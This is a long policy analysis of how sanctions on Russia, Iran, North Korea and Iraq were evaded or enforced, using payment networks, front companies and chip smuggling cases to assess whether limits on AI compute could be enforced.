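Customs value is quantity multiplied by price, and Russia has been paying higher prices. If prices doubled, spending the same amount as before the war would buy half as many parts.

Korhonen and Simola's *From sanctions to price surges* compares the prices foreign exporters charged Russia with those they charged other buyers. Prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by an average of 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 and received 13% fewer (Ukrinform, *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*), so the price per unit roughly doubled. Turkish sellers also raised their prices for sanctioned goods, by 25–55% compared with their other exports.

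Brand also affected the price. *Decision to leave*, by Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, tracks the trademarks on goods entering Russia. The share of imports under Western trademarks fell from around 50% to around 35%, and their prices rose by up to 35 percentage points more than those of similar goods under neutral trademarks. Russian buyers replaced 23–40% of the lost Western-branded imports by switching to neutral brands, and a further 20% by buying the Western brand through middlemen. Chupilkin and colleagues also find that middlemen handled more of the trade, and charged more, where the manufacturer had taken a stricter public line on Russia. A manufacturer's refusal to sell evidently had some effect, though it didn't end the trade.

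*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) finds that Russia's import price index rose by 15.7% in a single quarter of 2022, even though its new suppliers came from cheaper countries. The goods may therefore also have been of lower quality. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) concludes that Russia moved towards lower-quality suppliers in China, Turkey and Kazakhstan.

If spending in 2023 was 98% of the pre-war level, a 35% price rise would mean Russia received about 73% of the pre-war quantity, and an 87% rise would mean it received about 52%. These price rises come from different sets of goods, so the range is only rough. The loss was larger than these percentages show because weapons factories were expanding and needed more parts than before, though the army could take parts that civilian manufacturers would have used.

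Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more for battlefield goods than China's other customers paid, or four times the price. This mark-up is hard to interpret, because Russia already paid more in 2021, and its premium over world prices, across all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on how they treat outliers and combine different products, and they make no claim about causes. The premium is clearest for computer-controlled machine tools, which Russia can buy almost nowhere except China and which are the only group of these goods it now imports more of than before the controls.

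### When Washington threatened the banks

By late 2023, the value of Russia's imports of battlefield goods had largely recovered. The coalition could not reach most of the companies selling them, but it could reach their banks. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which exposed those banks to secondary sanctions if they served Russia's military industry.

At first, banks had to worry mainly about customers linked to weapons production. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the military industry to include practically everyone it had sanctioned over Russia, more than 4,000 people and organisations, including Sberbank and VTB. A bank in Guangzhou or Istanbul that accepted a payment from either could now lose its dollar accounts, even if the payment was for ordinary consumer goods.

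Banks reacted to the first version of the order within weeks by asking for more documents, holding payments and sending many back. Turkish exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier, and Chinese exports in March were down by about 16%. EconPol notes that Russian imports fell during this period even though strong demand in Russia and the rouble's rise in real terms would normally have increased them. Payment problems are the most natural explanation for the fall.

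China's exports to Russia recovered from the fall and grew by about 4% over 2024 as a whole. Risinger and Hilgenstock also found no immediate rise after the order in the premium that Russia paid for Chinese battlefield goods, which had already doubled in 2023, when Chinese sales took off. If the order had driven many sellers out of the market, those who remained should have been able to charge more. But the order may still have burdened Russian buyers in ways that customs records would not show, such as the fees they pay agents to get money to China and two-month waits for parts.

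Payment problems have outlasted the fall in trade. *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* (Ma, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sberbank, complained of constant gaps in the payment system. He said payments needed extra intermediary banks, which "often reject payments without providing a detailed explanation". By then, two and a half years after the order, most trade between China and Russia had already moved to roubles and yuan. Changing the currency doesn't help much if the bank at the other end still has dollar business it could lose.

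### How Russian importers pay now

Suppose a Moscow distributor owes an electronics seller in Shenzhen 10 million yuan, which was about 125 million roubles in September 2026. Before 2022, the distributor's bank would have sent the money through SWIFT and a correspondent bank. Now, if the seller's bank is one of China's largest, it may refuse any payment from Russia.

The distributor can ask the seller to open an account at a smaller bank. A regional Chinese bank with no American customers has little to lose from US sanctions. The Wall Street Journal has described one little-known bank that handles billions of dollars in payments for Russia and Iran, according to the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews (2026). Such a bank can keep handling these payments as long as Beijing tolerates it, though concentrating so much trade in a few banks makes those banks easier to find.

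VTB's branch in Shanghai, the only branch of a Russian bank in China, offers another route. A Russian company with an account there can pay a Chinese supplier by domestic transfer. But the supplier's bank can see that the transfer comes from VTB, and in June 2024 the US Treasury added the Shanghai branch to VTB's entry on the sanctions list. In September 2026 the Treasury sanctioned VTB again, this time for helping Iran (U.S. Treasury, *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*). BFM.ru's *США расширили санкции против ВТБ из-за связей с Ираном* (2026) reported that foreign banks still dealing with VTB now faced an additional risk of secondary sanctions.

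Russia also has its own messaging system, SPFS, which its central bank began building in 2014. A Russian bank cut off from SWIFT can use it to send payment instructions to any bank that has joined, but this doesn't give the receiving bank a reason to accept them. The EU has forbidden EU banks operating outside Russia to connect to SPFS, and the US Treasury has warned that joining may lead to sanctions. CIPS, China's system for cross-border yuan payments, likewise doesn't give a bank that wants to keep its dollar accounts a reason to accept Russian payments.

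With netting, no payment has to leave either country. Suppose a Chinese refinery owes a Russian oil company 10 million yuan, and a Russian distributor owes its Chinese electronics supplier the same amount. An agent can have the refinery pay the supplier in China and the distributor pay the oil company in Russia. This settles both debts, and each bank sees a transfer between two local companies. Russia sells China a great deal of oil, so agents have plenty of debts to match, but they must find amounts that fit, and each party must trust the agent.

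The largest known operator of such schemes is A7, a payments company backed by the Russian state. It uses what the US Treasury calls sub-agents, companies set up to disguise payments for sanctioned customers as ordinary business. A supplier's bank sees only the sub-agent, as the Malaysian bank in the earlier example saw only a front company. A7 is also behind a rouble stablecoin, a digital token that the issuer promises to exchange for roubles. A Russian importer buys the tokens with roubles. An agent abroad then swaps them for a dollar-linked token or local currency and pays the supplier.

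Much of A7's money enters the system as cash. *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow* (Rowley and Baghdasaryan, 2026) cites leaked records showing that the company processed at least 283 tons of banknotes, worth more than $14 billion, between November 2024 and July 2025. Customers brought the cash in bags to counters at wholesale markets. A bank abroad cannot trace such a payment back to the person who started it.

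A7 claimed in January 2026 to have handled $91.5 billion, equal to about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025, according to *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). The company has an interest in exaggerating, but American investigators traced more than $17 billion through its sub-agents, which is still more than Russia spent on battlefield goods in all of 2023. The United States had sanctioned A7 and several related companies in August 2025, five months before A7 claimed to handle more than 2,000 transactions a day.

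### Trade and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Russian imports from China fell by 11% in the first nine months of 2025, to $74 billion, according to BOFIT (2025), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Payment problems may have contributed, but Russia's economy had also slowed. Trade then recovered, and in summer 2026 BOFIT (2026) reported that China–Russia trade was on course for record highs that year in both directions. Russia's goods imports from all countries rose 14% year on year in the first half of 2026, to $161 billion, which BOFIT attributes partly to the strong rouble. Machinery, equipment and vehicles accounted for about half of these imports.

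According to bankingnews.gr's *Αμερικανικό μπλόκο στο γιουάν* (2026), the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had fallen to 22% by November 2026 as large Chinese banks withdrew, and the rouble had become the main currency in Russia's trade with Asia. If that figure is right, the threat of secondary sanctions changed how Russia and its partners pay far more than how much they trade.

Enforcement became stricter in the same period. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) lists the main steps. In April 2026 the EU used a three-year-old tool for the first time to restrict exports to a whole country, Kyrgyzstan, which had been re-exporting European machine tools and telecommunications equipment to Russia. In July the EU sanctioned 94 banks and financial institutions, four of them outside Russia, and banned transactions with 14 foreign crypto platforms and service providers,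 three of them linked to A7.

The EU then added about 1,600 people and organisations to its sanctions list in October, the list's largest expansion since the invasion, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026). Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the measures would make Russian weapons "significantly harder, slower and more expensive" to produce, which is a weaker claim than saying they would stop production. A month later, nearly five years after the first Russian banks were disconnected from SWIFT, the European Commission proposed banning transactions with about 60 more and removing them from the system, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026).

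Politics explains some of the slowness. Every EU member must agree to new sanctions. Hungary and Slovakia delayed the April package by two months over oil deliveries, and governments weakened the July package before they adopted it. The United States waived its sanctions on Russian oil at sea from mid-March to mid-June 2026, because the war with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil was scarce. KSE Institute estimates that high energy prices brought Russia at least $35.7 billion in extra export earnings over four months. That would pay for nearly three years of battlefield goods at the 2023 rate.

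### From components to AI servers

Russia needed five months to rebuild its supply of controlled electronics. The leading AI developers roughly double their compute in that time, so a similar interruption in supply would help an export control on AI chips much more than it would help a fixed cap on training.

The mark-ups would matter even less. Paying four times the normal price for the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would raise a government's bill from $310 million to about $1.24 billion. Russia earned several times that extra $930 million in an average month of the 2026 oil windfall. Halving the number of chips would not keep a government under a low cap either, since 5,000 chips could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about six days.

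Most items on the Russian list are small, cheap and widely used, unlike AI servers. A courier can carry thousands of microcontrollers in a suitcase, and the manufacturer has no reason to ask where each one went. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and a full rack of Nvidia's newer chips weighs well over a tonne. Far fewer companies sell or buy these systems, so a seller or customs officer is more likely to notice a suspicious order.

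However, weight alone is not much of an obstacle. The 1,250 servers in the example would weigh about 160 tonnes, and A7 moved much more than that in banknotes.

A more important difference is what happens after delivery. A chip in a missile has to work once, on its own circuit board, while thousands of AI chips have to work together for weeks, with fast network equipment between them and steady power and cooling. Some chips in a cluster of that size fail every week, and the state cannot return them under warranty. The manufacturer can also refuse repairs, spare parts and technical support. But a government can supply its own electricity, buy extra servers for parts, and download much of the necessary software or have someone abroad do so. Refusing service would probably reduce the cluster's output without shutting it down.

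Russia could also buy some substitutes from China, an option that AI chip buyers may lack. China replaced nearly all the static converters, a common power component, that coalition countries used to sell to Russia. Its share of reported converter exports to Russia rose from about half in 2021 to 95% in 2025. China had not done the same for processors. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that Hong Kong took over that trade instead, which suggests to them that the chips were still largely coalition products shipped by a longer route. Advanced AI chips are even harder to replace, and China is short of them itself. A Chinese reseller with 10,000 of them would have eager customers at home, so a sanctioned state would have to outbid those customers or find its chips elsewhere.

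## Iran, North Korea and Iraq: weapons programmes under financial isolation

Russia kept most of its foreign trade while Western governments tried to stop particular goods. Iran, North Korea and Iraq each faced much harsher isolation for a decade or more. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, then far exceeded them after the United States abandoned the agreement. Iraq never rebuilt the nuclear programme it lost in 1991.

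### Two campaigns against Iran

In March 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks, and in July the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. The United States targeted payments for the oil that Asian countries still bought. Banks in those countries risked losing their New York accounts if they handled the payments, unless their country kept reducing its purchases. From February 2013 the money also had to stay in the buyer's country, so Iran could spend an Indian refinery's payment on Indian rice or medicine but could not bring it home.

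Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to about 1.1 million between 2012 and 2015, and more than $120 billion of its reserves was inaccessible in foreign banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2018). The report also says the economy shrank by 9% a year over the period, which is almost certainly too high, because four such years would have cut output by nearly a third. *Iran Under Sanctions*, a study of the later American campaign, finds that real income per person fell by 6.8% a year in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate of 2012–2015.

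Iran's enrichment programme grew throughout the harshest period of its financial isolation. In early 2012 Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges at its main plant. These machines concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 at two sites. Iran made the centrifuges itself and needed only certain materials and parts from abroad.

Pressure and diplomacy then led Iran to limit its programme, which the trade restrictions had failed to do. Iran agreed to freeze the programme in November 2013, a few months after electing a president who had promised to get sanctions lifted. In July 2015 it signed a full agreement with the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).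 The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2022) notes that many experts credit sanctions with contributing to Iran's decision to accept these limits. But the United States had also dropped its long-standing demand that Iran stop enriching altogether, and accepted a small programme under inspection.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again that November, although EU law did not require it this time and European governments wanted to save the deal. Evidently, Washington can influence SWIFT too.

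The second campaign did more economic damage than the first but achieved less. Income per person fell by about 14% in two years, yet Iran refused to negotiate a broader deal and began to exceed the agreed limits in mid-2019. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. By 13 June 2025, when the IAEA made its last estimate, this stockpile had reached 440.9 kilograms (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

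Iran made a deal under the sanctions of 2012 but not under those of 2018, and the amount of economic damage can't explain why. International support and Iran's trust in the United States probably matter more. Europe, the UN Security Council and most buyers of Iranian oil took part in 2012, whereas the United States acted alone in 2018. It had also just left an agreement that Iran was keeping, so Iran had little reason to believe that new concessions would bring lasting relief.

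### Recovery, UN sanctions and war

*Iran's Exports Under Sanctions* (2026), from Stanford University's Iran 2040 Project, finds that Iran's exports also recovered. Sanctions reduced them between 2018 and 2020, but they began to rebound in 2021, and by 2024 both oil and non-oil exports were higher than at any time under the nuclear agreement. The study attributes the rebound mainly to the Biden administration's decision to enforce sanctions less strictly because it wanted new nuclear talks and stable relations with China. Later the war in Ukraine raised oil prices and drew American sanctions officials' attention to Russia. Iran had meanwhile become better at evading sanctions.

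Evading sanctions costs Iran 13–18% of its oil revenue compared with selling at world prices, according to Iranian government estimates. A government that considers the programme vital can tolerate that loss. The Stanford study also estimates that complete sanctions relief would produce only a one-time increase in Iran's GDP of about 6.2%, through higher oil exports. If that is right, offering to lift sanctions provides less leverage than it did in 2015.

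Iran's enrichment advanced both when its exports were collapsing and when they were growing. It stopped, at least at the known plants, only when Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan, whose exact location inspectors do not know, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant only the day before the bombing began.

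Britain, France and Germany then brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted. The sanctions took effect in September 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. The Iranian currency collapsed in December and food prices jumped, but the Stanford study finds that exports held up through February 2026. At the end of that month the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites came under attack again.

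The bombing also ended the inspections. Iran has kept the IAEA out of the damaged sites since June 2025, and the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the agency's board meeting in November 2026 (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Inspectors could weigh Iran's highly enriched uranium before the war, but the IAEA now cannot establish how much Iran has or where all of it is.

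### How Iran's shadow banking works

Iran sells oil and buys foreign goods through what American officials call shadow banking, a network of exchange houses, front companies and bank accounts abroad. An exchange house is a firm licensed to deal in foreign currency and send money for customers. Iranian exchange houses also run front companies in Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which make and receive payments for sanctioned Iranian clients.

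A typical chain begins with a small independent refinery in China that buys Iranian oil and pays a trading company outside Iran. The money passes to a shell company, which has an address and a bank account but no real business. This shell is often registered in Hong Kong and banks in mainland China. It wires dollars to a second shell in Dubai, which pays a shipping firm, an equipment supplier or another shell. Each dollar transfer passes through a correspondent bank in New York.

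FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, measured part of this traffic in *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025), which covers payments of $500,000 or more during 2024. Analysts dropped any they could not link to Iran using other information, leaving 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion. Companies in Hong Kong sent nearly half the money, and companies in the UAE, almost all of them in Dubai, received 62% of it. Only 166 companies accounted for 95% of the activity.

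About $413 million in payments involved companies that may have been buying export-controlled technology for Iran, a third more than the $310 million cost of 10,000 AI chips in the earlier example. In one case, a Hong Kong shell company sent $60 million in five months to eight possible procurement companies in Oman and Qatar. So a heavily sanctioned government can apparently move enough dollars through New York in a single year to buy 10,000 AI chips, though in many smaller payments.

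Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026) summarises new figures that FinCEN published in November 2026. Banks had flagged about $14.7 billion between January 2025 and August 2026, or $735 million a month, compared with $750 million a month in 2024. In those 20 months the United States launched a new "maximum pressure" campaign, UN sanctions returned and two wars began, but the flow that FinCEN could see and the methods used hardly changed.

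The routes may have shifted a little. Over the 20 months, the largest ran from banks in mainland China to banks in the UAE and carried $2.6 billion. Transfers to the UAE from Singapore and from Britain came next, with between $900 million and $1 billion each. In 2024, shell companies alone seem to have moved about as much from Chinese accounts to the UAE in 12 months as the largest route carried in those 20.

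These totals could be too high or too low. Hilotin (2026) stresses in *Nearly $15 billion in possible Iranian 'shadow banking' flagged by US Treasury* that they cover payments "potentially linked" to Iran, so some may be innocent. Better detection could also raise the total while the real flow fell. But FinCEN counts only payments that banks notice and report, so it misses oil that Iran sells for yuan through regional Chinese banks and oil it exchanges directly for Chinese goods, services and military equipment. Such barter involves no cross-border payment for a bank to block, and the Stanford study puts it at 32% of oil exports in Iran's 2025–26 budget.

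Flagging a payment also does not necessarily stop it. Banks were still filing reports on 2024 payments in July 2025. By the time a pattern becomes clear, the goods may have arrived and the company may have closed.

The Treasury can respond by threatening the banks that hold the accounts. In an announcement, it estimated that the UAE branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank, processed about $1.8 billion for 103 possible Iranian front companies between January 2024 and June 2026. The proposed penalty would forbid American banks to hold correspondent accounts for those branches, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Only $520 million of the $1.8 billion moved in the last 12 months, so the business was already declining when the Treasury acted. In November the United States also sanctioned two dozen exchange houses and front companies (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked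 to Iran's shadow banking networks*). It says that Iran's central bank oversees the whole system. The central bank can presumably replace a few dozen companies, but each replacement needs a bank willing to open an account for it.

### North Korea and the frozen $25 million

The Treasury first showed in September 2005 how much banks could fear losing a correspondent account. It accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea and proposed to bar it from the American financial system. Depositors withdrew about a third of their money within days. The Macau authorities took over the bank and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. Banks in other countries then voluntarily dropped North Korean customers because they feared being barred too.

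The sum was tiny, but North Korea boycotted nuclear talks over it. In October 2006, 13 months after the American announcement, it tested its first nuclear bomb. In February 2007 it agreed to shut its plutonium reactor, but insisted on getting the money back first. Even with American permission, no commercial bank would handle the funds, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank eventually had to pass them on to a private Russian bank. North Korea shut the reactor that July.

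Supporters of financial sanctions often cite this episode, which shows that a small measure can cause a determined state real trouble. But the gain was temporary. North Korea expelled inspectors in April 2009 and tested a second nuclear bomb in May. It conducted four more tests, the last in September 2017, and the Security Council responded to each with further sanctions. By the end of 2017 North Korea had also tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland.

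Before 2016, sanctions on North Korea mainly targeted arms, luxury goods and named companies, while ordinary trade with China continued. In 2016 and 2017, the UN banned the country's main exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, and limited its oil imports. SWIFT also cut off the last North Korean banks in 2017. South Korean estimates suggest that exports fell by more than 80% in 2018 and that the economy shrank by about 4%. The heaviest pressure came after North Korea had developed most of the weapons it wanted, and it has kept them.

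North Korea also needed relatively little from abroad. It mined its own uranium and made plutonium in its own reactor. It got centrifuge designs and sample machines from a Pakistani smuggling network, then learned to build more. An embargo that begins after such a transfer can block much less.

China, which accounts for over 90% of North Korea's recorded trade, feared a state collapse on its border more than a nuclear-armed neighbour, and it tightened or loosened sanctions enforcement accordingly. Russia has become a second protector, buying North Korean shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine and, in 2024, vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that investigated sanctions violations.

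### Stolen cryptocurrency as state income

North Korea has replaced some of its lost export earnings through theft. The UN panel was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion in total. The FBI said North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

The largest theft happened around 29 October 2026. Hackers took more than $6.3 billion within minutes from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). The FBI attributes the attack to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. The sum is more than twice North Korea's recorded foreign trade in 2024.

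A thief can move stolen tokens without a correspondent bank. Whoever holds the secret key to an address can transfer its contents, and the network doesn't check a sanctions list. But investigators can follow the tokens because the ledger is public. The hackers behind the Binance theft converted most of the money into Ether, a widely traded token, through thousands of apparently automated transactions (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI published a list of addresses and asked exchanges and other services to refuse transfers from them. It expected the thieves to use decentralised platforms and instant-swap services (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

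North Korea will not get to spend the full $6.3 billion, because exchanges will freeze some tokens and the brokers who turn the rest into ordinary money take a share. But a tenth of the total would pay for the 10,000 chips twice over. Stolen cryptocurrency makes it much harder to stop a purchase by cutting off the buyer's funds. North Korea would still have to find a seller who will accept the money, and then get the servers into the country.

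### Iraq and the UN escrow account

The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the war, the Council kept the ban and made relief conditional on disarmament. Iraq sold almost no oil for six years, apart from shipments that other governments tolerated, mainly to Jordan. The official exchange rate had valued one dinar at about three dollars, but by the end of 1995 a dollar bought about 3,000 dinars on the open market.

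Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear programme, and inspectors from the UN and the IAEA now had the right to search for it anywhere in the country. They destroyed equipment and buildings, and by early 1994 the IAEA had removed all the known uranium that Iraq could have used in a bomb. Inspectors also installed cameras at factories that could return to weapons work. From 1996, exporters had to notify the UN when they sold Iraq goods that might have military uses, so inspectors could check whether a machine was where the buyer had said it would be.

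The oil-for-food programme, which began in December 1996, gave the UN control of Iraq's legal income. Buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN account at a bank in New York. Iraq chose what to import and from whom, but the UN released money only for contracts it had approved, and any member of the Security Council's sanctions committee could put a contract on hold. In 2002 contracts worth about $5 billion were on hold, most of them at the request of the United States.

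The financial controls on Iraq were far stricter than the bank controls on Iran or Russia, which a new front company can often get past. Payments from Iraq's main source of income needed approval in advance, and a front company could not get at the money.

Iraq still evaded the controls. An independent inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, found that Iraq made about $11 billion by smuggling oil outside the UN's Oil-for-Food programme. Iraq collected another $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges on oil and kickbacks from suppliers, who padded their prices and paid the difference back. Much of the smuggled oil went to Jordan, Turkey and Syria, and the United States tolerated the sales to Jordan and Turkey, which were its allies. Iraq also imported about 380 missile engines in breach of the embargo.

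### Did sanctions disarm Iraq?

After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons. It found no stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. In a 2004 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Containing Iraq: Sanctions Worked*, the sanctions scholars George Lopez and David Cortright attributed this to sanctions. They argued that the embargo kept most of the oil money out of Saddam Hussein's hands, blocked the imports he would have needed to rebuild, and gave him a reason to put up with inspectors.

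Critics give more credit to the inspectors and the 1991 bombing than to sanctions, because the bombing had destroyed much of Iraq's programme before sanctions could work. A lack of money alone can't have been the obstacle, since smuggling brought in an average of about $900 million a year, nearly three times the cost of the 10,000 chips.

Iraq's weapons programme did not revive between December 1998 and November 2002, when inspectors were out of the country, so inspections can't be the whole explanation. During that time Iraq still could not openly buy specialised machinery, and it faced regular American and British air strikes. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam's main goal was to end sanctions, which gave him a reason to avoid getting caught. It judged that he meant to resume weapons work once they ended. If so, sanctions had delayed that work only for as long as governments could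 maintain them.

The sanctions on Iraq were becoming harder to maintain. By 2001 Iraq was exporting oil through a pipeline to Syria without UN permission, and Russia and France wanted the embargo to end. Lopez and Cortright reply that the Security Council agreed on a narrower list of restricted goods in 2002, which might have kept the system going for longer. The 2003 invasion came before this could be tested.

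### The civilian cost

The embargo impoverished ordinary Iraqis. Salaries became nearly worthless, and most of the population came to depend on government rations. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian operation in Iraq resigned in protest, Denis Halliday in 1998 and Hans von Sponeck in 2000.

The death toll is much less clear. A 1999 survey by the Iraqi government and UNICEF found that child mortality in most of the country had risen from 56 deaths per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. This finding led to the famous estimate of half a million additional child deaths. Surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 data. The half-million figure is probably wrong, but Iraqis did go hungry and their living standards did collapse.

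Exemptions for food and medicine helped less than intended in Iran and North Korea. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that banks and suppliers were refusing legal sales of medicine to Iran for fear of American penalties. UN agencies in North Korea lost their banking channel in 2017 and had to rely on cash.

Broad sanctions can also strengthen the people they are meant to weaken. Rations made Iraqis more dependent on their government. In Iran's barter trade, contractors close to the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects the regime, receive a disproportionate share of the Chinese goods. Enforcing a compute restriction by cutting off a whole economy would do similar harm, and governments would have to justify that harm to the public for as long as the restriction lasted.

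### What separated the cases

| Case | Participation | Inspectors | Protecting power | Need for foreign equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012–2015 | Broad, including most oil buyers | At declared sites | Weak; China and Russia backed UN sanctions | Some materials and parts |
| Iran since 2018 | United States alone at first; UN sanctions again from 2025, disputed by China and Russia | Less access from 2021; none at bombed sites since June 2025 | China, as the main oil buyer | Some materials and parts |
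| North Korea since 2006 | Nearly universal on paper | None since 2009 | China, later Russia too | Little after the 1990s |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Nearly universal, with tolerated smuggling | Until 1998, and from November 2002 | None | Heavy |

Several conditions changed together from case to case, and there are too few cases to tell how much each one mattered. Statistical studies of sanctions cover many more cases, but few involve a state willing to accept almost any hardship. Iran's two sanctions campaigns provide the cleanest comparison because the country and the programme stayed the same. Iran's need for foreign equipment hardly changed between them, but participation in the sanctions and trust in the promised relief both fell, and the second campaign failed. Broad participation therefore seems to matter more than the severity of the damage in changing a government's mind.

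Whether sanctions can deny a state the means to build a programme probably depends most on how much it relies on foreign equipment. Iran and North Korea could import designs and samples and then make centrifuges at home, so each smuggled machine could lead to thousands more. An AI chip such as the H100 cannot be copied this way without an advanced chip factory, so a state that has smuggled in 10,000 chips and wants 100,000 must go back to the market for the rest. In this respect a compute programme looks more like Iraq's weapons programme than North Korea's. That should help enforce a restriction with a high threshold. It helps much less with a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a single successful shipment would be enough to break.

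Nearly every other measure was weaker when a powerful country protected the target. China bought Iran's oil when others stopped and kept North Korea's economy going, while no power did as much for Iraq. China would be less able to help a state that wanted AI chips, because it is short of them itself, but it could still help with payments and shipping.

Governments also needed inspections to know whether Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. Sanctions and inspectors had kept it from doing so, but after four years without inspections the American government did not believe this, and in 2003 it went to war partly over weapons that no longer existed. Governments that relied on banks and customs officers to enforce a compute limit would face similar doubts. They might know how many shipments they had stopped, but they would need people or instruments inside the sanctioned country's data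 centres to find out how many had arrived.

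## AI chips bought through front companies and third countries

China offers the best evidence of how many AI chips a country can obtain despite export controls. Chinese buyers have kept getting advanced chips without the required American licences. Most of them can make ordinary dollar payments, unlike buyers in Russia or Iran, so their success shows what export controls achieve without much help from banks. A state that had also lost access to dollars would probably find the same purchases harder.

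### From the order to the Chinese market

The known cases follow a similar pattern. The official buyer is a company that sellers may legally supply, such as an American shell company, a Singapore trading firm or a Malaysian cloud provider. It tells the seller that the chips will go to a data centre in an unrestricted country. A logistics firm then repacks the servers and sends them, sometimes through several other countries, to Hong Kong or mainland China, where a dealer usually sells them to the final user.

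Smugglers have to hide the trade only until the chips reach China, because Chinese law doesn't forbid their resale. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers and repair shops that salvage parts from banned processors. The most detailed study of the trade, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 dealers in 2024. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000, a fifth of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example.

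Brokers' mark-ups are moderate. In two deals that Epoch AI lists, they resold $180 million worth of chips for $230 million and $50 million worth for $103 million. By comparison, Russia was paying China about four times the normal price for battlefield goods by 2025.

Some of this traffic appears in shipping records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

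National trade statistics suggest much larger flows. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how countries record trade. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that China records where imports were made, while some exporters, such as Taiwan, record where they ship goods. If Malaysia also records the shipping destination, an ordinary server built there and sold to China through Singapore would appear in China's figure but not in Malaysia's. Nanos and his co-authors still suspect that AI chips are involved, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000–450,000 on average, far more than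 an ordinary server. They also believe that the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The best-documented American case involves Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman who owned a shell company called Hao Global. In October 2024 he started buying Nvidia chips from Lenovo, which sells servers in the United States. The Wire China reports, based on court documents, that he agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the first 60 circuit boards, worth $10.8 million, were for an American customer. The real buyer was in Shenzhen, and a courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

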